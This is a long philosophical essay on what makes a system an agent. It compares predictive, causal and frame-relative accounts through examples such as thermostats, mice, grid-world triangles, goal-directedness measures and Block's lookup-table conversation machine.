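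People can also act against their own survival. A hunger striker who refuses food to win a concession from the government is plainly acting, even though the refusal is killing him. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by saying that an agent may maintain its habits, the coherence of its behaviour or its psychological stability, as well as its body. It can also adopt norms from its society. The hunger striker harms his body to remain someone who keeps his word to his comrades. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends the approach in this direction, tracing agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

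The reply works less well for someone who wants to die, such as a terminally ill woman who refuses further treatment so that her life will end. Her habits and character will end with her body. We could say that she is maintaining her values, but if acting on any wish counts as maintaining something, the condition no longer excludes much. A defender might say instead that only a self-maintaining being can act, but that its actions don't all have to maintain it. That fits the woman, whose cells are repairing themselves while she decides, but it gives up the connection between action and self-maintenance that was supposed to make the bacterium's swimming an action.

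Fulda has a better reply. He holds that all natural agents have biological goals, but these include reproduction as well as survival, so a salmon that swims upriver to spawn and then dies is no exception. Cognitive agents, such as the woman, can also act on goals that aren't biological. But if her wish to die serves neither survival nor reproduction and is still her own, something else must make it hers, and a machine that has never needed to keep itself alive might have that too.

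## Does the predictive test rule anything out?

On the predictive view, we don't need to settle whose goals a system is pursuing, only whether ascribing goals to it helps us predict what it does. The usual objection is that this makes everything an agent, because we can invent a goal to suit any behaviour. For example, we could say that a boulder that rolls down a hill wanted to reach the bottom or, if it sticks halfway, that it wanted to stop there.

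### The lectern

Dennett raises this objection himself. Someone could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett says that if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one.

Dennett answers that describing a lectern as having beliefs and desires gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, this kind of description is often the only practical way to work out what will happen next.

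Taken alone, this answer makes agency depend on what the observer knows. A visitor who had never seen furniture might learn something from being told that the lectern wants to stay where it is. Dennett's reply about the Martians helps here, because they would miss something if they ignored the stockbroker's beliefs, whereas nobody misses anything by ignoring the lectern's. The lectern fails the test because a description without goals does better. "It stays where it is unless something moves it" is shorter than the story about the civilised world, and it also covers the case where porters carry the lectern into the corridor. The story would need another desire to explain why the lectern didn't resist them.

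### Goals that fit everything

Computer scientists met a version of the same problem when they tried to infer goals from behaviour. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from the actions and looks for rewards that would make them the best ones available, which is the reverse of how the Atari-playing program DQN works.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given course of behaviour optimal. Setting every reward to zero always works, because then no action is better than any other. A mouse that wants nothing does equally well by running to the cheese or away from it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such answers silly, but Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can rule out all-zero rewards. Ng and Russell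 dealt with this problem by preferring the rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

The zero reward is consistent with everything the mouse might do, so it doesn't help us predict what the mouse will do. It is therefore less of a problem for Dennett than it seems, and refutes only the idea that a system has a goal whenever its behaviour is consistent with one.

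Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result that is harder to dismiss. To get from what someone wants to what she does, we also need to know how she goes about getting it, including her biases and mistakes. They call this her planner. If *R* is her reward function, *p* her planner and π everything she would do in every situation, then

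*p*(*R*) = π

We can observe only π, and for any π and any *R* there is some *p* that makes the equation true. Suppose a woman orders tea every morning. She may like tea and be sensible about getting it. But she may also hate tea and be so perverse that she always chooses what she likes least. She may want nothing and follow a routine that desires wouldn't change. Or she may have no interest in tea as such and want, at each moment, to do exactly what she then does.

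Watching her for longer won't help, because the proof already assumes that we know everything she would do. Choosing the simplest explanation won't help either if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair of planner and reward. By this measure, hating tea and being perverse is about as simple as liking tea and being sensible, since we only have to reverse two signs. The fixed routine with no desires is among the simplest explanations, because it needs little beyond the list of what she does.

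Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation we would actually give is more complicated than these, because it has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such facts. They conclude that people understand each other only because they share assumptions about what it is normal to want and how people normally reason, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

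Dennett's rule that we should begin by ascribing desires for food, comfort and survival is an assumption of this sort. With it, he can say that the woman likes tea, but his successful predictions don't support that claim over the perverse alternative, which predicts the same orders. So the result limits what we can learn from prediction about *which* goals an agent has.

Saying that each thing wants to do whatever it does is weak support for the claim that everything has goals. Such a desire, like a fixed routine, has to include the whole list of the thing's actions. We could write that list for a lectern or a boulder, but adding "and it wanted to" would make the list longer without improving any prediction. To find out whether talk of goals is useful, we have to compare it with the best description that leaves goals out.

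### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a comparison of this kind into a requirement. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) agrees with most of what Dennett says about the mind, but thinks Dennett "skids" down to attributing beliefs and desires to thermostats because he never states when such attributions are legitimate. Under Bennett's unity condition, they are legitimate only if they unite episodes of behaviour that no single mechanical description unites.

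He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. The movements may well bring it food, but one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. Once we know this, attributing a desire for food to the creature explains nothing more.

An animal might run after one meal, swim after another and climb for a third, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. A physiologist could explain each episode separately, and more deeply than we can by mentioning food, but those explanations wouldn't show what the episodes have in common. All they share is that the animal could do something to get food and moves in a way that tends to get it. If we see this, we can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even if we don't know how it will do so.

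An animal that seeks food must also be able to make mistakes. Suppose it usually snaps up flies, but sometimes snaps up a piece of bark that the wind blows past. We could say that it mistook the bark for a fly, or that it only ever wanted something small and dark, and got it. Bennett would look at what else the animal does, and wouldn't need to know what its ancestors ate. If it has other ways of catching flies, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have evidence that it wants flies and was wrong about the bark.

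We couldn't rely on the pattern for predictions if it were a coincidence, so Bennett adds that something must explain why one animal has so many ways of getting food. Either evolution kept them because they got food, or the animal learned them for that reason. Dretske would accept only learning as an explanation.

A thermostat set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit fails the unity condition because the rule "when the temperature falls below the setting, it closes the switch" covers every case. We can also say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was too cold, wanted it at 65 degrees, and thought that closing the switch would help, but we don't need to. The rule also fits thermostats however they measure temperature, which is the advantage McCarthy saw in ascribing beliefs to them.

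Bennett still thinks a thermostat shares something with animals that a vending machine lacks. The thermostat does a particular thing when that will bring about a particular result. Nothing a vending machine does gets coins into it, so taking in coins can't be its goal. If its goal is to get rid of bottles, then any coin that works serves that goal, whether or not it is the right kind, so the machine never makes a mistake.

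The unity condition excludes the thermostat for the right sort of reason, and it doesn't depend on what the thermostat is made of. An artificial system could meet the condition if its behaviour were varied enough. Dennett's improved thermostat, which recognises shivering people and shops around for fuel, probably would. But Bennett accepts that systems meet the condition to different degrees, and he gives no way to measure the degree. We can always replace "it seeks food" with a list of rules such as "if it smells a rabbit, it runs" and "if it hears one in a burrow, it digs". He doesn't say how long the list must be before we should explain the behaviour by the goal instead.

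### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) answer that question for a very simple world. They call a system a device when we describe it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent when we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. The same system can be described both ways, so they calculate which description better accounts for what it does.

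Their world is a grid with some walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time. If it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square in front of it. There are four possible last moves and six possible contents of that square (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons), which makes 24 situations. With four possible responses to each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules. If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a step that lies on a shortest route there. Both descriptions allow occasional departures from the rule or the route.

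Nobody tells the program which rule or which balloon is involved. It averages the predictions of all the devices to get one figure for how probable the observed moves were, and does the same for the agents. Statisticians call each of these averages a mixture. The researchers report the negative natural logarithm of each probability. If *D* is this figure for the devices and *A* the figure for the agents, a *lower* figure means that the mixture predicted the moves better. They assume that the triangle was equally likely to be an agent or a device before it moved, so Bayes' rule gives

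P(agent | data) = e^(−*A*) / (e^(−*A*) + e^(−*D*))

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, *D* is 18.16 and *A* is 11.31. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^(−11.31) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−6.85)), which is 0.9989, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1. The other results below are calculated the same way.

| What the triangle does | *D* | *A* | Odds, starting from even |
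|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | About 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |
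| Changes goal on the way, and the agents may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Changes goal on the way, and the agents may not | 64.49 | 92.14 | About a trillion to 1 for a device |

The paper's log posterior for the wall-follower would give odds of only about 31 million to 1, which doesn't match its likelihoods. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

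These results answer the charge that the predictive test is trivial, since the test could have counted a system that runs in circles as an agent and didn't. They also show that an agent doesn't have to be very good at getting what it wants. The triangle that reaches the blue balloon wastes 30 steps, but the balloon is hard to reach, and no simple rule about the square in front of the triangle would have brought it there.

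In the random case, the formula gives a probability of 92 percent that the triangle is a device, but this means only that the device description is the less bad of the two being compared. Someone who gave each of the four directions a probability of a quarter at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, and so predict the moves better than either mixture.

The starting assumption of even odds can matter too. If we had assumed that only one triangle in a thousand was an agent, the probability that the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was an agent would be slightly under a half. For the triangle that runs in circles, the change would make no practical difference.

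### Which goals may the agent have?

The triangle makes exactly the same moves in the last two rows of the table. It heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Much of this journey looks like a mistake if an agent must keep a single goal throughout, and a device predicts it better, but almost every step makes sense if an agent can change its mind.

At step *t*, the program gives a change of goal a probability of only 1/(*t* + 1), so an explanation with many changes becomes very improbable. Without this penalty, the program could account for a great many paths by adding a new goal every few steps, and the triviality objection would return.

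People change their minds, so it seems reasonable to let the triangle do so too. But that reason comes from what we know about people. We can use the triangle's moves to test how well changeable agents fit them once we have included such agents among the possibilities, but not to decide whether to include them. The odds move from a trillion to one against agency to 700 trillion to one in favour because the researchers considered another kind of agent.

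Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but reply that a simple rule about turning at walls removes the temptation. That may be right, but their calculation doesn't test it. The only goals they allow are the four balloons, so they could not have classified the triangle as an agent with the goal of avoiding walls or running in circles. A fairer test would include such goals and assign lower prior probabilities to the more elaborate ones.

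We could also let the devices be more complicated. In principle, the researchers would include every possible computer program and treat shorter ones as more probable. But some of those programs plan a route to a goal and follow it. We could then redescribe any agent as a device by including the planning in its program. This would add no more than the length of the planning part to the description. With enough evidence to outweigh that fixed addition, the two kinds of description become hard to separate.

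One remedy they consider is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite difficulty, because if the penalty applies to a device's computation but not to an agent's planning, almost everything may look like an agent. To offset this, the researchers suggest making complicated goals less probable. The size of this second penalty affects what counts as an agent, and we couldn't determine the right size by observing the triangle. It is one more of the choices that Abel and colleagues call a reference frame.

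So the calculation gives a definite answer once we have settled which devices and goals to compare and how probable each is to begin with. It still rules out a great deal. Someone who wants to call the circling triangle an agent has to name a goal for it and show that the goal predicts its moves better than the rule "turn at every step".

### The thermostat on the borderline

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat but don't apply their calculation to it. They say it is on a "knife edge" because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. It can be described as a device that starts heating if the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. If the descriptions predict its behaviour equally well and we start from even odds, *A* equals *D* and the probability that it is an agent is one half.

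Bennett would not call this a tie. He requires a goal to unify behaviour that a mechanical description treats as unrelated, so when the two descriptions do equally well, there is no reason to mention a goal. This seems right for a wall thermostat. We know every relevant fact about it, so a probability of one half doesn't reflect ignorance, and describing it in terms of goals gains us nothing.

The thermostat that learned when to start the heater on winter mornings is a better candidate. We would need a table of starting times for different outdoor temperatures to describe it as a device. We can describe it as an agent by saying that it wants the kitchen at 20 degrees by seven o'clock without wasting fuel. The table gets longer as the thermostat takes more conditions into account, but the goal stays the same.

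The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is an extreme case. It chooses a move directly from the position on the board and plays well even without searching through possible continuations, so in that sense it only reacts. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. That short description lets us predict moves only if we can work out which ones are good, which takes a great deal of calculation.

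Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a different test. Instead of comparing predictions, they check whether a system's physical changes are consistent with those of a rational agent that revises its beliefs and acts optimally on them. This usefully makes explicit what the beliefs and goals would have to be. But consistency alone is too easy to achieve, because every action is optimal when the reward is always zero. A test of this kind also needs a way to exclude goals that every action serves equally well.

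### Measuring goal-directedness

A more recent method, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), builds on Dennett's test and gives systems a score instead of sorting them into agents and devices. The method, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with pure guesswork.

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. To predict what a mouse that wants cheese will do, we also need to know how good it is at getting it. For each rate of success, the researchers take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. They then find the rate at which these predictions best match what the real mouse does. For a single choice, the score is

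MEG = max E[ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *d* is what the mouse does, *n* is the number of options, and *q* is the probability the model assigned to *d*. E is the average over what the mouse actually does, and "max" picks the rate of success that gives the best predictions.

If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model gives this a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing between the two directions gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

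This rules out the zero reward. If we assume the mouse wants nothing, we can only guess what it will do, so wanting nothing always scores 0. Similarly, a system can't score above 0 for a goal it can't affect. But the measure doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, because we can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming that it wants cheese but always chooses wrongly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this result could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

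The lectern is harder to rule out. If its only option is staying put, *n* is 1 and its score must be 0. But if we describe it as choosing at every moment between staying and leaving, it always stays, so it gets the highest possible score for wanting to be where it is. We can't learn from the formula that leaving was never an option.

A thermostat can score as high as the perfect mouse. If a room is too cold half the time and too warm the rest, and the thermostat always correctly chooses between turning the heater on and off, it scores 0.69. So does Bennett's sea creature, if it moves its tentacles exactly when there is food in the water and that happens half the time. MEG compares a goal's predictions only with guesswork, which the goal easily beats in both cases. It doesn't test whether a mechanical rule would predict the behaviour just as well, so a high score doesn't show that Bennett's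 condition is met.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of four rows and ten columns, where a program has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made the program act at random more often, its score fell toward 0. They also enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. Programs that played perfectly then scored lower for the official goal, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a program is trying to reach it. But the scores stayed high when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the programs' behavior, because the programs were heading for the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal predicted their moves better.

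Searching for the best goal could make the test trivial again. If a goal can concern the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can say it wanted to do exactly that. So measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would tell us very little, as MacDermott and colleagues note. They avoid the problem by measuring goals that concern something else, such as where the mouse ends up. But if the mouse is after something they didn't measure, its score may be misleadingly low. They treat a low score as a lack of evidence that a system has goals, not as evidence that it has none.

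Two later studies of language models set the goal before looking at the behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. It first estimates those abilities from smaller tasks, then tests how fully the model uses them in a larger one, for example by taking many measurements to get an accurate estimate. This separates a model that can't do something from one that can but doesn't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also compares a model's actions with the best ones for a given goal, but it changes the surroundings to see whether the behaviour persists and examines the model's internal representations.

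The researchers choose the goal in advance, so they can't tailor it to the behaviour as one can with the lectern, and the model can clearly fail. But a failure can have more than one explanation. A model that takes three measurements when it could have taken twenty may be pursuing accuracy only weakly, or it may also be trying to finish quickly.

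## Is agency in the system or in the observer's description?

The triangle turned away from one balloon and went to another. Orseau and colleagues classified it as an agent if they allowed agents to change goals, and as a device if they didn't. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They call the set of choices a reference frame, and conclude that a system can be an agent only relative to a reference frame.

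### Four choices

Abel and colleagues take the four conditions of agency in turn. To apply the first, we have to draw a boundary around the system, and there is often more than one place to draw it. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of him if he is using it to feel his way through a dark room, but we would probably count it as part of his surroundings if he is looking at it. Similarly, if a game-playing program uses a neural network with many layers, we could count all of them as the agent or only the last few. The best strategy for the agent can depend on which we choose.

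Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include. If we describe a room using only its temperature, the thermostat's switch and the heater, the thermostat turns the heater on. If we also include the householder setting the dial, we may say that she turns it on.

The third condition is having a goal. As with the lectern, we can invent a goal for anything. We could say, for example, that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle for ignoring such goals, and people who use different principles will disagree about which systems have real goals.

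Finally, a system has to adapt. Suppose a program makes different moves in different positions but always makes the same move in the same position. It adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if we require a change in the rule that connects positions to moves.

A system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, so if each condition depends on a choice, agency does too. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Two people could apply the argument to the same thermostat as follows.

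| Choice | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The wall unit and its setting | The wall unit, with the setting as an input |
| Causes included | Temperature, switch, heater | The same, and the householder's choice of setting |
| What counts as a goal | Any state the system tends to bring about | Only a goal that improves on a rule without goals |
| What counts as adapting | Any change in output when the input changes | Only a change in the rule |
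| Is it an agent? | Yes | No |

The two people can agree about how the thermostat works and still disagree about whether it is an agent. A different standard for adapting would be enough, even if they made the other three choices the same way.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues make the further claim that these choices are arbitrary. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100. Her velocity is 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and she has no velocity independent of a frame. But once we choose the carriage as the frame, her velocity is no longer up to us. We can also have good reasons for choosing the carriage, such as wanting to know when she will reach the buffet.

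Some facts about motion, such as whether the train braked, are the same in every steadily moving frame. Similarly, some things may be agents in every frame that anyone has reason to use. A woman who learns French and moves to Lyon passes in both columns of the table. Abel and colleagues cite a theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes we treat as meaningful. So we could define a frame in which learning French isn't adapting, but it is hard to think of a use for it.

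They admit they don't know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but suggest predictive success might be one. If it is, the choice isn't arbitrary.

Comparing agency to velocity makes the argument that agency is frame-dependent look stronger than it is in one respect. We can calculate a train passenger's velocity along the track by adding the train's velocity to her velocity in the carriage. No similar calculation converts one standard for whether a thermostat adapts (its output changes) into the other (its rule changes). People who use these two standards are asking different questions about the thermostat. Choosing a system's boundary is like choosing a frame in physics, but choosing what counts as a goal or as adapting is closer to choosing a definition, so it is unsurprising that whether something is an agent depends on what we mean by "agent".

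### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find agents by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe stops the water as well as a valve does, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

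In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. Once the mouse has had enough trials to learn this, it should start going left. It should also go left if we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. If we make both changes, it should go right again.

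Kenton and colleagues separate what happens on one occasion, such as where a mouse ends up on the ice, from the rules behind it, such as how slippery the ice is. They change each rule in turn and check whether any other rule changes in response. The mouse's rule for choosing does, so its choice is a decision. To identify the mouse's goal, they check which of these responses would remain if a variable could no longer affect anything else. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, its rule for choosing would stop responding to how slippery the ice is. The rule would still respond to changes in how the mouse could get the cheese, even if getting the cheese had no further effects, so the cheese is its goal.

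This test improves on tests that look only at what a system actually does. The lectern would stay where it was even if leaving were the only way to remain at the centre of the civilised world, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues point out that Orseau's method might mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They add that the method can tell us little about a system that makes only one choice between two options, because any description of the system's behaviour is already about as short as it can be.

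A wall thermostat fails the test because, if we replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reward. The training process would have produced a different program if actions had different effects, but the finished program won't adjust. On this definition, DQN is no longer an agent on its own once its engineers switch off its learning, although Butlin says it still is.

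Including the designers makes the test much easier to pass. If a plumber chose the rock because it fitted the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would have adapted to a wider pipe. But that seems to be because the plumber is an agent, not because the rock is one. Similarly, the mutant bacteria that swam toward a sugar they couldn't use did not adjust when reaching it stopped doing them any good. If we count them as agents because natural selection might eventually change their descendants, we are talking about the lineage instead of the individual bacterium.

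The result also depends on which variables we include. In one common kind of learning program, a part called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and a part called the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. If Kenton and colleagues include the critic's estimates as a variable, they find two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. If they leave the estimates out, they find one agent trying to get reward. They regard both descriptions as correct, though the second is less detailed.

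Another diagram includes both the actor and the critic but treats only the critic as an agent. Someone who used it would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the reward. Experiments on the actor would show that the diagram was wrong. So although we choose the variables, we have to find out what the agents are.

However, the experiments are not sufficient on their own. In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a critic objects that the method doesn't specify which variables are events and which are rules. If a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, we could say that she is following the same rule as always or that she has changed her plan for the day. A rule changes only under the second description, and the test depends on rules changing.

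### Agents as systems plus interpretations

Some researchers study what it takes to treat something *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. Biehl and Virgo take this approach with their consistency test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which you have to act without seeing everything that matters.

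One of their examples is a machine that stores a single number, *m*, between 0 and 1. We can interpret *m* as the machine's confidence that something hidden is in the first of two conditions. The machine takes action 2 if *m* is at least 0.1188, and action 1 otherwise. Suppose *m* is 0.5, so it takes action 2. According to the model we are using to interpret it, the hidden thing will then be in the first condition with probability 0.45. The machine now receives a signal that has a probability of 0.9 in the first condition and 0.4 in the second. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

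(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine doesn't explicitly use Bayes' rule. When it receives this signal, it replaces *m* with 9/5 − 72/(5*m* + 60), which is also 0.648. Its other updates match Bayes' rule too, and its actions are the best given these beliefs and a certain set of rewards. So we can consistently interpret it as a rational agent.

An interpretation can fit a machine even if the hidden things it describes don't exist, and the machine never receives the rewards. The machine's supposed beliefs must be consistent with each other, but they needn't be true. Biehl and Virgo therefore propose to call the pair of system and interpretation an agent, which makes agency depend on both the system and the description. The same machine can be part of several agents if several interpretations fit.

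McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only how a system would behave given any series of inputs and ignore what is inside it. They interpret the system by imagining an environment for it and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system behaves in the way that makes success most likely to occur at least once in that environment.

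Beliefs of this kind can differ from what we normally call beliefs. Suppose a woman has sent an important email and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it arrived. She sends it again, because a second copy matters only if the first was lost. Someone who saw only the second sending could interpret her as certain that the first email was lost. In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, a system's beliefs can be revised by always assuming that it hasn't yet succeeded, even if it probably has.

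They show that every system has some permissible interpretation, though it may be a trivial one. They also prove that if a system always responds in the same way to the same history, we can imagine an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one, because any departure from it would make success impossible. For example, a lectern could be interpreted as believing that it must stay still to have any chance of success.

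For this reason, the more technical *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether the kind of test Orseau and colleagues use can in principle tell agents from non-agents. The theorem shows that we can't identify agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal in some imaginable world. But Orseau and colleagues compare how well particular descriptions predict behaviour, and describing the lectern as afraid of moving would fail that comparison for the same reason as describing it as loving the civilised world.

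McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which interpretations are better than others. They suspect that the answer involves the limits on what a system can do. They discuss an absent-minded driver who has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns, he leaves too early, and if he never turns, he misses both exits. If he chooses at random at each exit, with even odds of turning, he has one chance in four of getting home. We can see why choosing at random is sensible only if we know how limited his memory is.

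Someone who thinks agency is in the observer's description could say that the mouse also follows a single fixed rule, which connects everything that has ever happened to it with its next move, so in one sense nothing about it adapts. But the mouse and the lectern differ whatever frame we use to describe them, because the mouse would go left if we moved the cheese and the lectern would stay where it was.

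### Levels of abstraction

An observer who leaves out the wrong things may miss real differences or see some that aren't there. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, say that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction used to consider it. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), they define a level of abstraction as a set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated range of values and a stated feature of the system that it represents. Someone tasting a wine might record its colour, sweetness and acidity, while someone ordering it would record the maker, vintage and price. Neither set is the correct one for wine, but the taster's set doesn't contain enough information to place an order.

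They imagine watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and a capture seems random. If we also watch the rows, we can reconstruct the whole game, and the apparent randomness disappears because it came from our limited view.

Floridi and Sanders give three guidelines for agency at a level of abstraction. The system must respond to stimuli by changing its state, be able to change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. Suppose we can observe only a room's temperature and whether the thermostat's switch is on. One evening, the switch comes on although the temperature hasn't changed, and from then on it comes on at 20 degrees instead of 17. The thermostat seems to have acted spontaneously and changed its own rule, so at this level it meets all three guidelines. If we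 can also observe the dial's position, we find that the householder turned it, and the thermostat now meets only the first guideline.

The fuller view of the thermostat is better than the poorer one, because we can use it to explain why the thermostat looked like an agent in the poorer view, but not the reverse. Adding detail doesn't always remove an agent, though. If we added every neuron in the mouse's brain to our observables, the mouse would still go left when the cheese moved.

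### Evidence of agency

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees that we can describe a system at different levels, but treats agency as a real capacity that doesn't depend on the observer. For Dennett, being an intentional system just means being predictable from the intentional stance, whereas List takes the stance's success as evidence of agency. Similarly, physicists have reason to believe in gravity because assuming it explains a great deal, but gravity doesn't consist in that explanatory success.

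List needs another account of agency, and his is close to the causal view. In his account, agents act on beliefs and desires, and a desire represents a state to be reached or ranks the possibilities. For an agent to control what it does, its beliefs and intentions must also make the right difference to its actions. For example, List raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention he wouldn't have raised it, and with the intention he would have raised it even if the circumstances had been slightly different. The exact state of his neurons doesn't make this difference, because he would have raised his arm even if a few of them had been in another state.

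This answers the worry about observers better than Dennett's definition does. If the Martians can predict us without mentioning our beliefs, they lack one kind of evidence that we are agents, but we are still agents. It also allows observers to be wrong in both directions. A system could be very predictable from the intentional stance without being an agent, as the remote-controlled puppets were, and an agent could be too erratic for anyone to predict.

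The intentional stance may be useful for describing a system and still be dispensable. List puts thermostats and chess computers in this category. We can say that a chess computer considers its options and chooses the one it rates highest. We can also say, without mentioning choice, that a fixed function takes it from each position to the next. He thinks the second description explains its behaviour equally well, so attributing free will to the computer would over-interpret it. In his view, we should treat something as making choices only if doing so clearly gives a better explanation.

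This argument is more convincing for the thermostat, whose rule fits in a sentence. The chess computer's function covers far too many positions to write out in full. In practice, we would have to define it by saying that the computer makes the move with the highest score, which describes a choice. List mentions this objection in a footnote but doesn't pursue it. He also says that some AI systems may be so complex that we can't in practice explain them without treating them as agents. By that standard, the chess computer has a better claim to agency than he allows.

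Even where the stance is dispensable, the system may still have goals. If we can predict a thermostat equally well with and without talk of goals, our success is not evidence that it has goals or that it lacks them. The simpler explanation gives us a reason not to assume that the thermostat has desires, but we already know how it works, so we don't have to guess. By List's definition, it would have a desire if something in it represented a temperature to be reached, and the position of its dial might do that. We can't find out whether the dial represents a target for the thermostat, or only for the person who turned it, by comparing explanations of when the heater comes on.

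## Does it matter what is inside a predictable system?

On the predictive view, if two systems would behave alike in every situation, either both are agents or neither is, however differently they work inside. Ned Block imagined a machine to show that the same claim about intelligence is false, and his example is also a problem for the predictive view of agency.

### A machine that looks up its replies

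Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by typing. Before anyone talks to it, a very large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent character, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When you respond, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

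Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything you typed, but he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

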